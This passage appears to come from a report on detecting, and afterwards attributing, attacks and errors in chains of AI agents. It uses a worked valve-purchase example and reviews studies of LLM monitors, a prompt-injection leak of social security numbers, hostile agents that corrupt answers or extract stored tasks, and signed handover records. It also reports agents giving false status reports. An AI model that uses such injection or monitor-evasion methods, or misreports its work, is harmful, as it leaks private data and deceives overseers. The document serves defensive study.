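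These detectors score agents, whereas tests of SEAgent count successful attacks, so the results would not be comparable even on the same data. A detector could identify nine of ten hostile agents and still miss the one that places orders. Results on a fixed set of attacks also become less informative once designers know the set. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of detector, addresses this with tests that its makers can refresh.

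Comparing neighbouring agents works best when one suddenly behaves differently from the rest. It works less well once a fault has spread, because when a whole group has accepted the same error, as in Xie and colleagues' experiments, the unusual agent is the one that disagrees.

The method also needs a graph of the whole network. A company that runs 50 agents on one platform can draw that graph. In the valve purchase, the manufacturer can draw only its own agent, the broker's agent and the edge between them, which leaves almost nothing to compare.

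### A language model that reads the session

A language model can judge whether an agent's actions make sense given what the user wanted. The ride-hailing company Uber uses one in its ADR system, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *ADR*. A program on employees' computers collects the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and results, and details of the available tools. If a user asked for a summary of a support ticket and the agent read login keys and contacted a website, these records would show the mismatch.

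ADR judges each session in two stages. GPT-4o first screens all sessions and clears only those that are plainly harmless. Claude Sonnet 4 then examines the rest and can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policies.

The researchers tested ADR on 302 tasks, 42 of which contained attacks, with an average of 28.5 tool calls per task. ADR caught 28 of the attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three competing detectors caught between 8 and 17 attacks and flagged 30 to 40 harmless tasks. On AgentDojo, ADR caught all 38 attacks but flagged three of 55 harmless tasks. ADR's designers built the larger test from attack techniques they had already catalogued, and ADR consults a collection of known attacks. Without that collection, its detection rate fell to 59%.

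An ADR analysis took 18.5 seconds on average, and about 30 seconds when the second model was involved. The delay at Uber is longer because the program on employees' computers collects records only once an hour, so ADR can raise an alarm long after the agent has acted. It found hundreds of passwords and keys that employees had accidentally shared outside the company, often too late to prevent the exposure.

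ADR has run at Uber for more than ten months and handles over 10,000 sessions a day. Of the alerts that reached human analysts, 34% were real problems, 17% were real but harmless (mostly from Uber's own security testers), and 49% were false. Sessions with large amounts of code caused many of the false alarms. Uber cannot calculate a detection rate for live use, because nobody knows how many attacks ADR missed.

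Hostile text can manipulate a model that reads it, including one used as a monitor. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* gives this as a reason to prefer graph methods to additional guardian agents. Uber fixes the version of each model and repeats its tests before any change, which protects more against accidental drops in performance than against a determined attacker.

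### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose 100,000 chains run each day and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would produce:

- 0.9 × 10 = 9 true alerts
- 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is true. At ten minutes each, a day's alerts take 168 hours to check, a full day's work for 21 people. Better detection hardly changes this, since catching all ten harmful chains instead of nine would add only one true alert. For half the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 9 / 99,990, or about one in 11,000 harmless chains.

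Most tests are too small to show whether a monitor is that accurate. ADR raised no false alarms in 260 tasks, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would raise more than 1,000 false alerts a day in this example. The first sequence rule in prodnull's test, which was tested on far more sessions, would raise two or three a day.

Uber's alerts were correct much more often than those in the example, probably because leaked passwords and keys are fairly common. Li and colleagues call most other kinds of attack exceedingly rare, so a company that used the same system only to look for hostile suppliers' agents might get a much larger share of false alerts.

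False alarms also add up along a chain. If each hop has its own monitor with a 1% false alarm rate, and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless ten-hop chain triggers at least one alarm is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

With 100,000 chains a day, that is about 9,600 false alerts. To keep the false-alert rate for the whole chain at 1%, each hop's monitor would need a rate of about 0.1%. Checking every tool call is harder still, because a 1% false-alert rate per call would trigger an alert on about a quarter of harmless tasks as long as those in ADR's test. If the monitors tend to make mistakes on the same unusual chains, fewer chains trigger false alerts, but each of those triggers several.

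In the valve purchase, the alerts would also go to four different companies. The broker may dismiss a weak signal that would look serious next to another weak signal at the supplier.

### How data leaked despite access control

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack in which every agent used access it legitimately had. The test used a small office system with a central orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that sends email. The database had a public table of employees and a private one with their social security numbers. Only privileged users could reach the private table, and the database agent had the same access as whoever was using the system.

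The attacker had no such access, so they placed hostile text in the public table. When a privileged user later asked an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent read the text along with the answer. In successful attacks, it fetched the private numbers and got the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker. The access control worked as designed, because the user was entitled to see the data.

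The researchers ran the system 3,000 times on each of five models from 2025. GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers about once in every four to nine questions, depending on the set-up, and GPT-4.1 about once in 17 to 56. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them by email, but in a variant where the attacker wanted the numbers copied into the public table, it copied them about once in 78 to 500 questions. Even a rate of one in 500 would produce a leak after about five days in a company where 100 people each ask one question a day.

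The most relevant result for monitoring came from mixing models. When Claude Sonnet 4 ran the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, attacks succeeded about once in every six to 16 questions. The database agent had paraphrased the hostile text in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator never received the original, which its model often recognised as suspicious. A monitor that read only the messages to the orchestrator would have seen the same paraphrase.

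Naik and colleagues did not test any monitors, but they recommend one at every step. SEAgent's rule against sending sensitive personal data by email would probably have stopped the email attack if someone had labelled the private table correctly. The rule would also have stopped a personnel manager from emailing the same data for a legitimate reason. Stopping the variant that copied data into the public table would have required a separate rule.

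### What monitors lack the information to catch

Each method depends on a different kind of information, and so tends to miss different things:

| Method | Tends to catch | Information it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules over sequences | Known harmful sequences | Which other sequences are harmful |
| Data-flow tracking | Forbidden flows, such as personal data reaching email | Whether data from a trusted source is true, or a permitted use is right |
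| Graph of agents | Abrupt changes, or one agent unlike the rest | Which view is correct when most agents share an error |
| Language model reading the session | Actions that do not fit the user's request | Facts and events outside the session |

Harm spread over steps that each look normal is hard for all four to detect. In the earlier example, the supplier's agent made the valve order far more expensive through a series of small, reasonable-looking changes. No known attack sequence matches this, every message follows a permitted route, and no agent changes abruptly. A language model that reads the whole negotiation could compare the final order with the original request. If the changes happened in separate sessions over three weeks, the model would need records from every session. SEAgent starts a new graph for each round of work and restores only the links it judges relevant to the next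 request.

A false but plausible result can look exactly like a true one. If the freight agent invents a delivery date, a data-flow monitor can record where the date came from but not whether a lorry will arrive. Reading the text more carefully may not help either. In Singh and Pawar's test, GPT-4o caught 72% of altered figures at first but only 51% once other agents had built explanations around them. The original filings would have shown which figures were altered, but the model did not have them.

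ADR did worst on misuse of permissions, catching only one of five attacks, while it caught all nine in the two categories it handled best. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the weakness is plausible because a monitor must know what a permission was for to recognize when an agent that really has it is misusing it. Access to company policies barely changed ADR's overall results, perhaps because written policies seldom include that detail. The manufacturer's policy, for example, may allow its agent to choose any approved broker without specifying what would make a choice bad.

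Monitors can also miss information that leaves through a permitted route. Tran-Truong and colleagues proved that a monitor that ignores the content of messages cannot prevent leaks through a sink that outsiders can observe. A monitor that does read the content still has to identify which facts are confidential. For example, a manufacturer can normally tell a supplier "We need the valves by Friday," but that message could give away a secret if the manufacturer is trying to hide that its production line has stopped.

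The records don't include events at another company. ADR collects its data from Uber's own computers, and SEAgent can draw an arrow only for a message it observes. If the broker's agent passes on the supplier's text as its own, the manufacturer's monitor will label that text with the broker's name and level of trust. A better model or a stricter rule at the manufacturer would still use the wrong label.

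### Combining methods and holding irreversible actions

Operators can reduce false alarms by counting an alert only when two monitors both raise it. Suppose each monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent. In the earlier example, the two together would produce about eight true alerts and ten false ones a day, compared with nine and 1,000 for one monitor. Real monitors that read the same logs will share some errors, so the gain would be smaller.

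ADR's two stages follow this principle, but the first stage lowers the detection rate. When the researchers removed it and sent everything to the second model, the detection rate rose from 67% to about 80%, but two false alarms appeared and the average analysis took 28 seconds. Uber kept both stages because false alarms lead to expensive investigations.

An operator can instead combine methods so that one catches what another misses. prodnull reports that one of its filters caught 80% of attacks that broke up or cut off text, and another caught all the reworded attacks. On 185 attacks and 234 harmless samples, the combined system caught 80.5% of the attacks, but it also wrongly blocked 3.8% of the harmless samples and gave needless warnings about another 18.4%. Agent Threat Rules, an open collection of detection rules, can also miss reworded attacks. Its makers recommend adding isolation,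 controlled access to credentials and human review of risky actions, according to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*.

It also helps to decide where an alarm should stop the work. Suppose only 2,000 of the 100,000 daily chains include an action that is hard to undo, such as a large payment, and all ten harmful chains are among them. Checking only those actions would produce nine true alerts and about 20 false ones. Harm is 50 times as common in this group, so a larger share of the monitor's alerts would be correct even though the monitor itself is no more accurate. Harmful chains that never reach such an action would go unchecked.

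Uber found that alerts about leaked passwords and keys came too late, so it added a check that runs before a prompt leaves the employee's computer and blocks the prompt if it appears to contain a secret. The check uses text patterns and a measure of how random a string looks, without a language model. Of the 212 different strings it flagged, 206 were real secrets, a precision of 97%. Precision does not measure how many secrets the check missed. Li and colleagues say that simple checks like this fail when an attack can be recognised only from its context.

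Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which software held each action that would take effect outside the agent's own system until it passed a check, which reduced irreversible mistakes. Mistakes on the agent's own machine are easier to reverse. In another experiment they cite, saved copies of the system restored files that an agent had changed, while rewinding only the conversation did not.

The manufacturer could hold every order for a minute while a program compares the price with past contracts and a language model compares the items with the buyer's request. The delay matters little when delivery takes a week. Messages to the broker are harder to hold because a conversation between agents may involve dozens of them, yet any one could reveal a contract price, and the disclosure couldn't be undone. A data-flow rule that takes milliseconds suits those messages better, as long as the manufacturer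 has labelled its contract prices as confidential.

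## Establishing afterwards which agent did what

If no monitor raises an alarm, 4,000 valves may arrive at a factory that wanted 400. At €12 each they cost €48,000, which is within the purchasing agent's limit. The manufacturer then needs to know which agent introduced the error, so that it can claim its money back from the right company and stop using that agent.

### Why separate logs do not settle it

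Each company's log may suggest that another company was at fault. The manufacturer's log contains a request for 400 valves, the supplier's contains a request for 4,000, and the broker may have kept no log. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how separate logs record each agent's own decisions but not how one agent's decision led to another's. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) points out that a company that controls the only record of an event can also alter or withhold it. According to *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), A2A defines messages and tasks but leaves open how companies keep a shared record of proposals, authority and decisions.

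Agents also write records that contradict each other or the facts. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents with private files worked for different people or companies. In one negotiation, an agent reported a document as "Approved and filed", but the agent leading its side found no approval record. Agents doing legal work listed documents as "not provided" without ever contacting the agent that had them. The researchers found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. They could check such claims themselves because they had logs from every agent's environment. Without those logs, they say, an outsider cannot tell a mistaken "not provided" from a lie.

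Even with complete logs, the agent that gives a wrong answer may not have caused the error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, but another misread it at step 16 and left out a film, so the answer given at step 19 was five instead of six. An attacker can produce the same pattern by getting an honest agent to deliver a false result.

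### Attacks on chains that nobody coordinates

In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (November 2026), Laws, Lazou and colleagues tested attacks of this kind and designed a signed record for tracing them. They used a "hop-by-hop" model in which no agent plans the whole task. The user sends the task to one agent, which decides which part it can do, does it, and picks another agent from a list of advertised skills. It sends that agent the original task, the completed work and the remaining work. This repeats until an agent decides that nothing is left to do and returns the result to the user. Each agent also consults a memory of past tasks when it divides the work.

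The researchers gave teams of four agents puzzles from HiddenBench, a test in which each agent holds facts that the others need. They ran 20 puzzles five times for each attack, with one randomly chosen agent as the attacker. Without an attacker, teams running on GPT-6.1 Sol solved 91% of the puzzles and teams running on the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 38%.

Five of the 13 attacks aimed to make the answer wrong. The table shows how often they succeeded, counting only tasks that reached the attacker and that the team had solved without one:

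| What the hostile agent does | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a wrong answer itself | 100% | 100% |
| Rewrites the user's task | 100% | 100% |
| Gets another agent to return a wrong answer | 86% | 91% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% |
| Changes the list of completed work | 43% | 56% |

With GPT-6.1 Sol, about 70% of the tasks reached the attacker, so even the attacks that succeeded on all of those tasks ruined only about 70% of the tasks the team could otherwise solve. The last two attacks were less reliable but better disguised, because they changed only what later agents had to work with.

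In four attacks, the hostile agent tried to raise costs by passing the task to the least capable agent, sending it round in circles, padding it with extra text, or declaring itself the coordinator through which all work had to pass. Padding made GPT-6.1 Sol read 7.7 times as many tokens as normal, although the task took only 1.3 times as long. The self-appointed coordinator caused the longest delay, making the Qwen teams take 3.2 times as long as normal. The GPT-6.1 Sol teams still solved 74% to 84% of the puzzles under these attacks, so a user would often have received a correct answer but paid much more for it.

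The other four attacks sought confidential information. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the attacker extracted stored tasks from one agent with a 94% match to the original text, and a 93% match when it asked every agent in turn. With Qwen the match was 55%, mainly because that model refused more often. These figures cover only the past tasks that an agent had retrieved as relevant to the current one, which may be a small part of its memory. Attempts to extract an agent's instructions got almost nothing from GPT-6.1 Sol (1%) and about a third of the text from Qwen.

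### A signed record of each handover

To make such attacks traceable, Laws and colleagues have every agent sign what it passes on and include a hash of the previous message. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different message with the same one. The message at step i is:

mᵢ = (task ID, time, i, deadline, sender, receiver, result, remaining work, allowed agents, H(mᵢ₋₁))

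The sender signs H(mᵢ), adds the message and signature to all the earlier ones, and sends the whole record to the next agent. The user sets the task ID, deadline and list of allowed agents in the first message, and these must stay the same throughout.

The valve purchase has to change slightly to fit this model, because each agent's work moves forward instead of returning through the broker. The manufacturer takes the role of the user. Three hops and a final reply then produce four entries:

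| Entry | From and to | Result | Remaining work | Hash included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manufacturer to broker | None | Offer for 400 valves, delivered | None |
| 1 | Broker to supplier | Supplier chosen | Quote for 400 valves, **altered to 4,000**; arrange freight | H(entry 0) |
| 2 | Supplier to freight company | 4,000 valves for €48,000 | Quote for delivery | H(entry 1) |
| 3 | Freight company to manufacturer | Complete offer | None | H(entry 2) |

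In this example, the supplier's agent has quoted for the wrong number of valves. To shift the blame to the broker, it changes 400 to 4,000 in the broker's entry, entry 1, before sending the record on. Entry 1 no longer matches the broker's signature or the hash in entry 2, which the supplier's agent computed from the original entry. The supplier's agent could compute a new hash and sign entry 2 again, but it cannot produce the broker's signature for the altered entry.

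Before starting work, the freight agent checks that:

1. the signatures and hashes are valid
2. the sender and receiver are the agents named in the message, and both are on the allowed list
3. the manufacturer signed the first message, and its task ID, deadline and allowed list have not changed
4. the deadline has not passed, and the time and step number are right
5. it has not already accepted this step of this task.

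For the first check, an agent can verify either the whole record or just the latest signature. If the freight agent verified only the supplier's signature on entry 2, it would accept the altered record. Laws and colleagues recommend verifying the whole record, because the extra time is negligible compared with the time the models take to run.

After the task, the manufacturer can give the record to an auditor. The auditor repeats the signature and hash checks on every entry. It also checks that the receiver in each entry is the sender in the next, that the steps and times are in order, and that the final entry contains a result for the manufacturer. It can ask the agents for their own copies too. If an agent has signed two different messages for the same step of the same task, the signatures prove that it broke the rules.

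As with a list of permitted sinks, the manufacturer must write the list of allowed agents before the broker has chosen a supplier.

### Why a broken link implicates two agents

Suppose the freight agent rejects the record and reports the supplier. The auditor can confirm that entry 1 does not match the broker's signature, but the freight agent could have received a valid record and altered it to discredit the supplier. Only an observer of their exchange could tell which of them altered the record, so the auditor blames both. It does not suspect the broker, because an honest supplier would have rejected a badly signed entry instead of adding to it.

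The same reasoning applies when a task disappears. If no result arrives by the deadline, the auditor finds the longest valid record and blames the last sender and the intended receiver. Provided that messages between honest agents always arrive, one of the two failed to pass the work on.

Laws and colleagues suggest that a reputation system could distinguish between the two over time. If the supplier's agent appears in broken links with several partners, it is more likely to be at fault. This would require many transactions and a way for the companies to share the results.

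In the valve example, the manufacturer can still answer its main question from the record. The broker's own copy of entry 1 is a request for 400 valves with a valid signature, while the supplier signed a quote for 4,000.

### What the 98% result measures

Since a signed message can still be false, the auditor's second part uses a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge the content. Software first removes the signatures and hashes, then lists what each agent was asked to do, what it did, what it produced and what it passed on, along with the number of hops and the total time. The model then has to name the malicious agent and give a reason.

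Across the 13 attacks, the auditor's answer included the malicious agent 98% of the time. Four attacks altered signed parts of the record, so the signature and hash checks always caught them while the task was running, but these checks blamed two agents each time. In the other nine, the language model named a single agent and was right 97% of the time on average, after about three seconds. Its accuracy was lowest on false intermediate results, at 83%. If an answer that blames two agents counts as half right, the overall score falls from 98% to 83%.

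The model's instructions made a large difference. On seven of the attacks, the model found the attacker 96% of the time with the researchers' instructions and 64% of the time with instructions adapted from Who&When, a public test for locating ordinary failures. The adapted instructions told the model to look for the agent whose mistake had led to the wrong solution. With them, it found only 14% of the agents that had stolen another agent's stored tasks, probably because such a theft often leaves the solution correct.

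The result also depends on the assumption that an attack has happened. The paper describes a setting with at most one malicious agent, but the auditor's instructions state that there is exactly one and that it must choose someone even if nobody looks malicious. On a harmless task, it would therefore always accuse an innocent agent. Suppose a manufacturer submits 100 suspicious purchases, of which 20 involved an attack. At 97% accuracy, the auditor would correctly name about 19 attackers and wrongly accuse about 81 agents. The 98% figure therefore does not measure how well the auditor can tell whether an attack took place, which is the task of the runtime monitors described earlier.

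The method also assumes that malicious agents act alone. If the broker and the supplier worked together, the broker could sign a new entry requesting 4,000 valves, and every signature and hash would be valid. The model might detect that the manufacturer had requested only 400, but it would identify only one of the two colluding agents.

Users must also be honest. A manufacturer that regretted its purchase could claim the offer never arrived, and the freight agent would have no signed receipt to prove otherwise.

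### Finding a fault when nobody attacked

Many failures are ordinary mistakes, and some happen entirely inside one agent. For example, the purchasing agent's software may shorten a long conversation to save space and lose the condition that the valves must not be brass. A log of tool calls would contain the order for brass valves, but neither that log nor a record of signed messages between companies would contain the loss of the condition.

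Shah and Kathrotia propose recording each point at which an agent's software moves or rewrites information, such as when it reads a document, shortens the conversation, writes to memory, delegates work or undoes a step. Each entry lists what went in, what came out, where the information came from and which conditions still apply, along with a hash of the previous entry. An investigator can then work backwards from the bad order to the lost condition. The entries average about 500 bytes and typically take less than a tenth of a millisecond to write.

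The researchers planted faults in 120 test runs. Using their records, they found the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the runs, compared with 16.7% using a log of tool calls and 10.8% using a standard tracing format. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the figure fell to 48.3%. They planted the faults at points that their records cover, so the method might do less well on unexpected failures. They also assume that the operator does not rewrite its own records, but in a dispute another company might suspect the operator of doing so.

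When investigators have only ordinary traces, a language model has to work out the connections itself. Who&When tests this on 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The model is told that the task failed, but no attacker was involved. The table below shows the best results from Deng and colleagues, published in October 2026. Their method first maps which earlier information each step used. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), published a month later, reports slightly lower scores on Who&When with different models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5. It also reports tests on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 runs that average 156 steps.

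| Method and test | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and colleagues, one known attacker among four agents | 98%, sometimes with a second suspect | Not measured |
| Shah and Kathrotia, planted faults with detailed records | Not measured | 98% |
| Deng and colleagues, Who&When | Up to 72% | Up to 53% |
| Luo and colleagues, Who&When | 65–70% | 45–47% |
| Luo and colleagues, LongRCA | About 52% | 22–24% |

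Deng and colleagues scored much higher on part of a newer test, Who&When Pro, identifying the responsible agent up to 85% of the time and the step up to 80% of the time. But that test may be easier than real investigations. According to *ReCast* (2026), the test's makers created each failure by inserting an error into a successful run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that this can leave clues. In runs of one agent system, choosing the last step that contained any reasoning identified the error 99.7% of the time. The 80% figure includes some runs of that system.

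Giving a model more text does not necessarily make it more accurate. When Luo and colleagues gave models the full text of every step in Who&When instead of a selection organised by handovers, accuracy in naming the agent fell from 65–66% to 57–58%. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise conclude that accuracy depends on both the model and how the trace is organised.

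These methods can help an investigator decide where to look first. But they identify the exact step only about half the time at best on Who&When, and less than a quarter of the time on long runs, so they are too unreliable to decide who should pay for the valves.

### Full records and business secrets

The signed record of Laws and colleagues is passed in full to every later agent. In the valve purchase, the freight company would learn the supplier's price. The manufacturer would learn which supplier the broker uses and what that supplier charges, and could buy from it directly next time. The record can show who received confidential information, but passing it on also discloses that information to more companies.

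The problem is worse when a trace contains health, legal or financial details about people who had no part in the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that showing such a trace to auditors may break the same rules the trace is meant to prove a company followed.

One solution is to share the hashes and keep the contents encrypted. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives each entry its own key. An operator can give an auditor the keys to three disputed entries out of a thousand, and the auditor can use the hashes to confirm that nobody has changed them. For companies that have not agreed on a neutral third party, the system regularly publishes a combined hash on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries. The operator then cannot rewrite earlier entries unnoticed.

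The operator still has to hand over the keys, and it can omit an event from the record. Tool names and times remain readable. An attacker who takes over the operator's computer can also write false new entries. *InterSAGE* (2026) reduces a related risk by keeping each agent's signing key in a protected part of the system, so an attacker who controls only the model or its memory cannot forge past entries.

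Encryption also prevents a language model from judging the contents. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes running the auditing model inside protected hardware, where it can inspect a company's data and report its findings without revealing the data to the other party. Small open models can run entirely inside the hardware. A stronger commercial model may judge better, but the company would have to trust the model's provider with some of its data.

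Two other approaches reveal even less information. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes how agents can leave a hidden statistical mark in the text they write, so someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote which part without seeing any logs. The method assumes that every agent applies its mark honestly, so it is better suited to tracing accidental errors than to catching a dishonest supplier. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could in principle show that a whole chain of agents followed a policy, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats their use across several handovers as an open research problem.

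### What a record can do after the harm

A dispute is usually about a specific claim, and each claim needs its own evidence. Alshammari and Bahsi built a program that checks whether a saved set of evidence supports a given claim, without contacting the companies' systems. A sender's signature shows who wrote a message, but only a receipt signed by the receiver supports the claim that it arrived. A record of the delegated authority is needed to show that an agent was entitled to act for its company. None of this evidence proves that the agent's decision was correct. The program rejected all 17 defective cases in one test, but the researchers used invented healthcare workflows, not real disputes.

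The broker's signed request for 400 valves and the supplier's signed quote for 4,000 would give the manufacturer good grounds to demand that the supplier take back the extra 3,600. The manufacturer could also remove the supplier from its list of allowed agents and check earlier orders for the same error.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) describes a scheme that automatically compensates a customer when the service an agent used has signed a receipt for what happened. If the only evidence comes from the agent's own operator, the claim goes to review. The scheme does not cover leaked data or irreversible transfers.

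Shah and Kathrotia also distinguish technical attribution from legal responsibility. Even if the record proves that the supplier's agent made the mistake, the manufacturer's contract may be with the broker. The broker might have to refund the manufacturer and then recover the money from the supplier.
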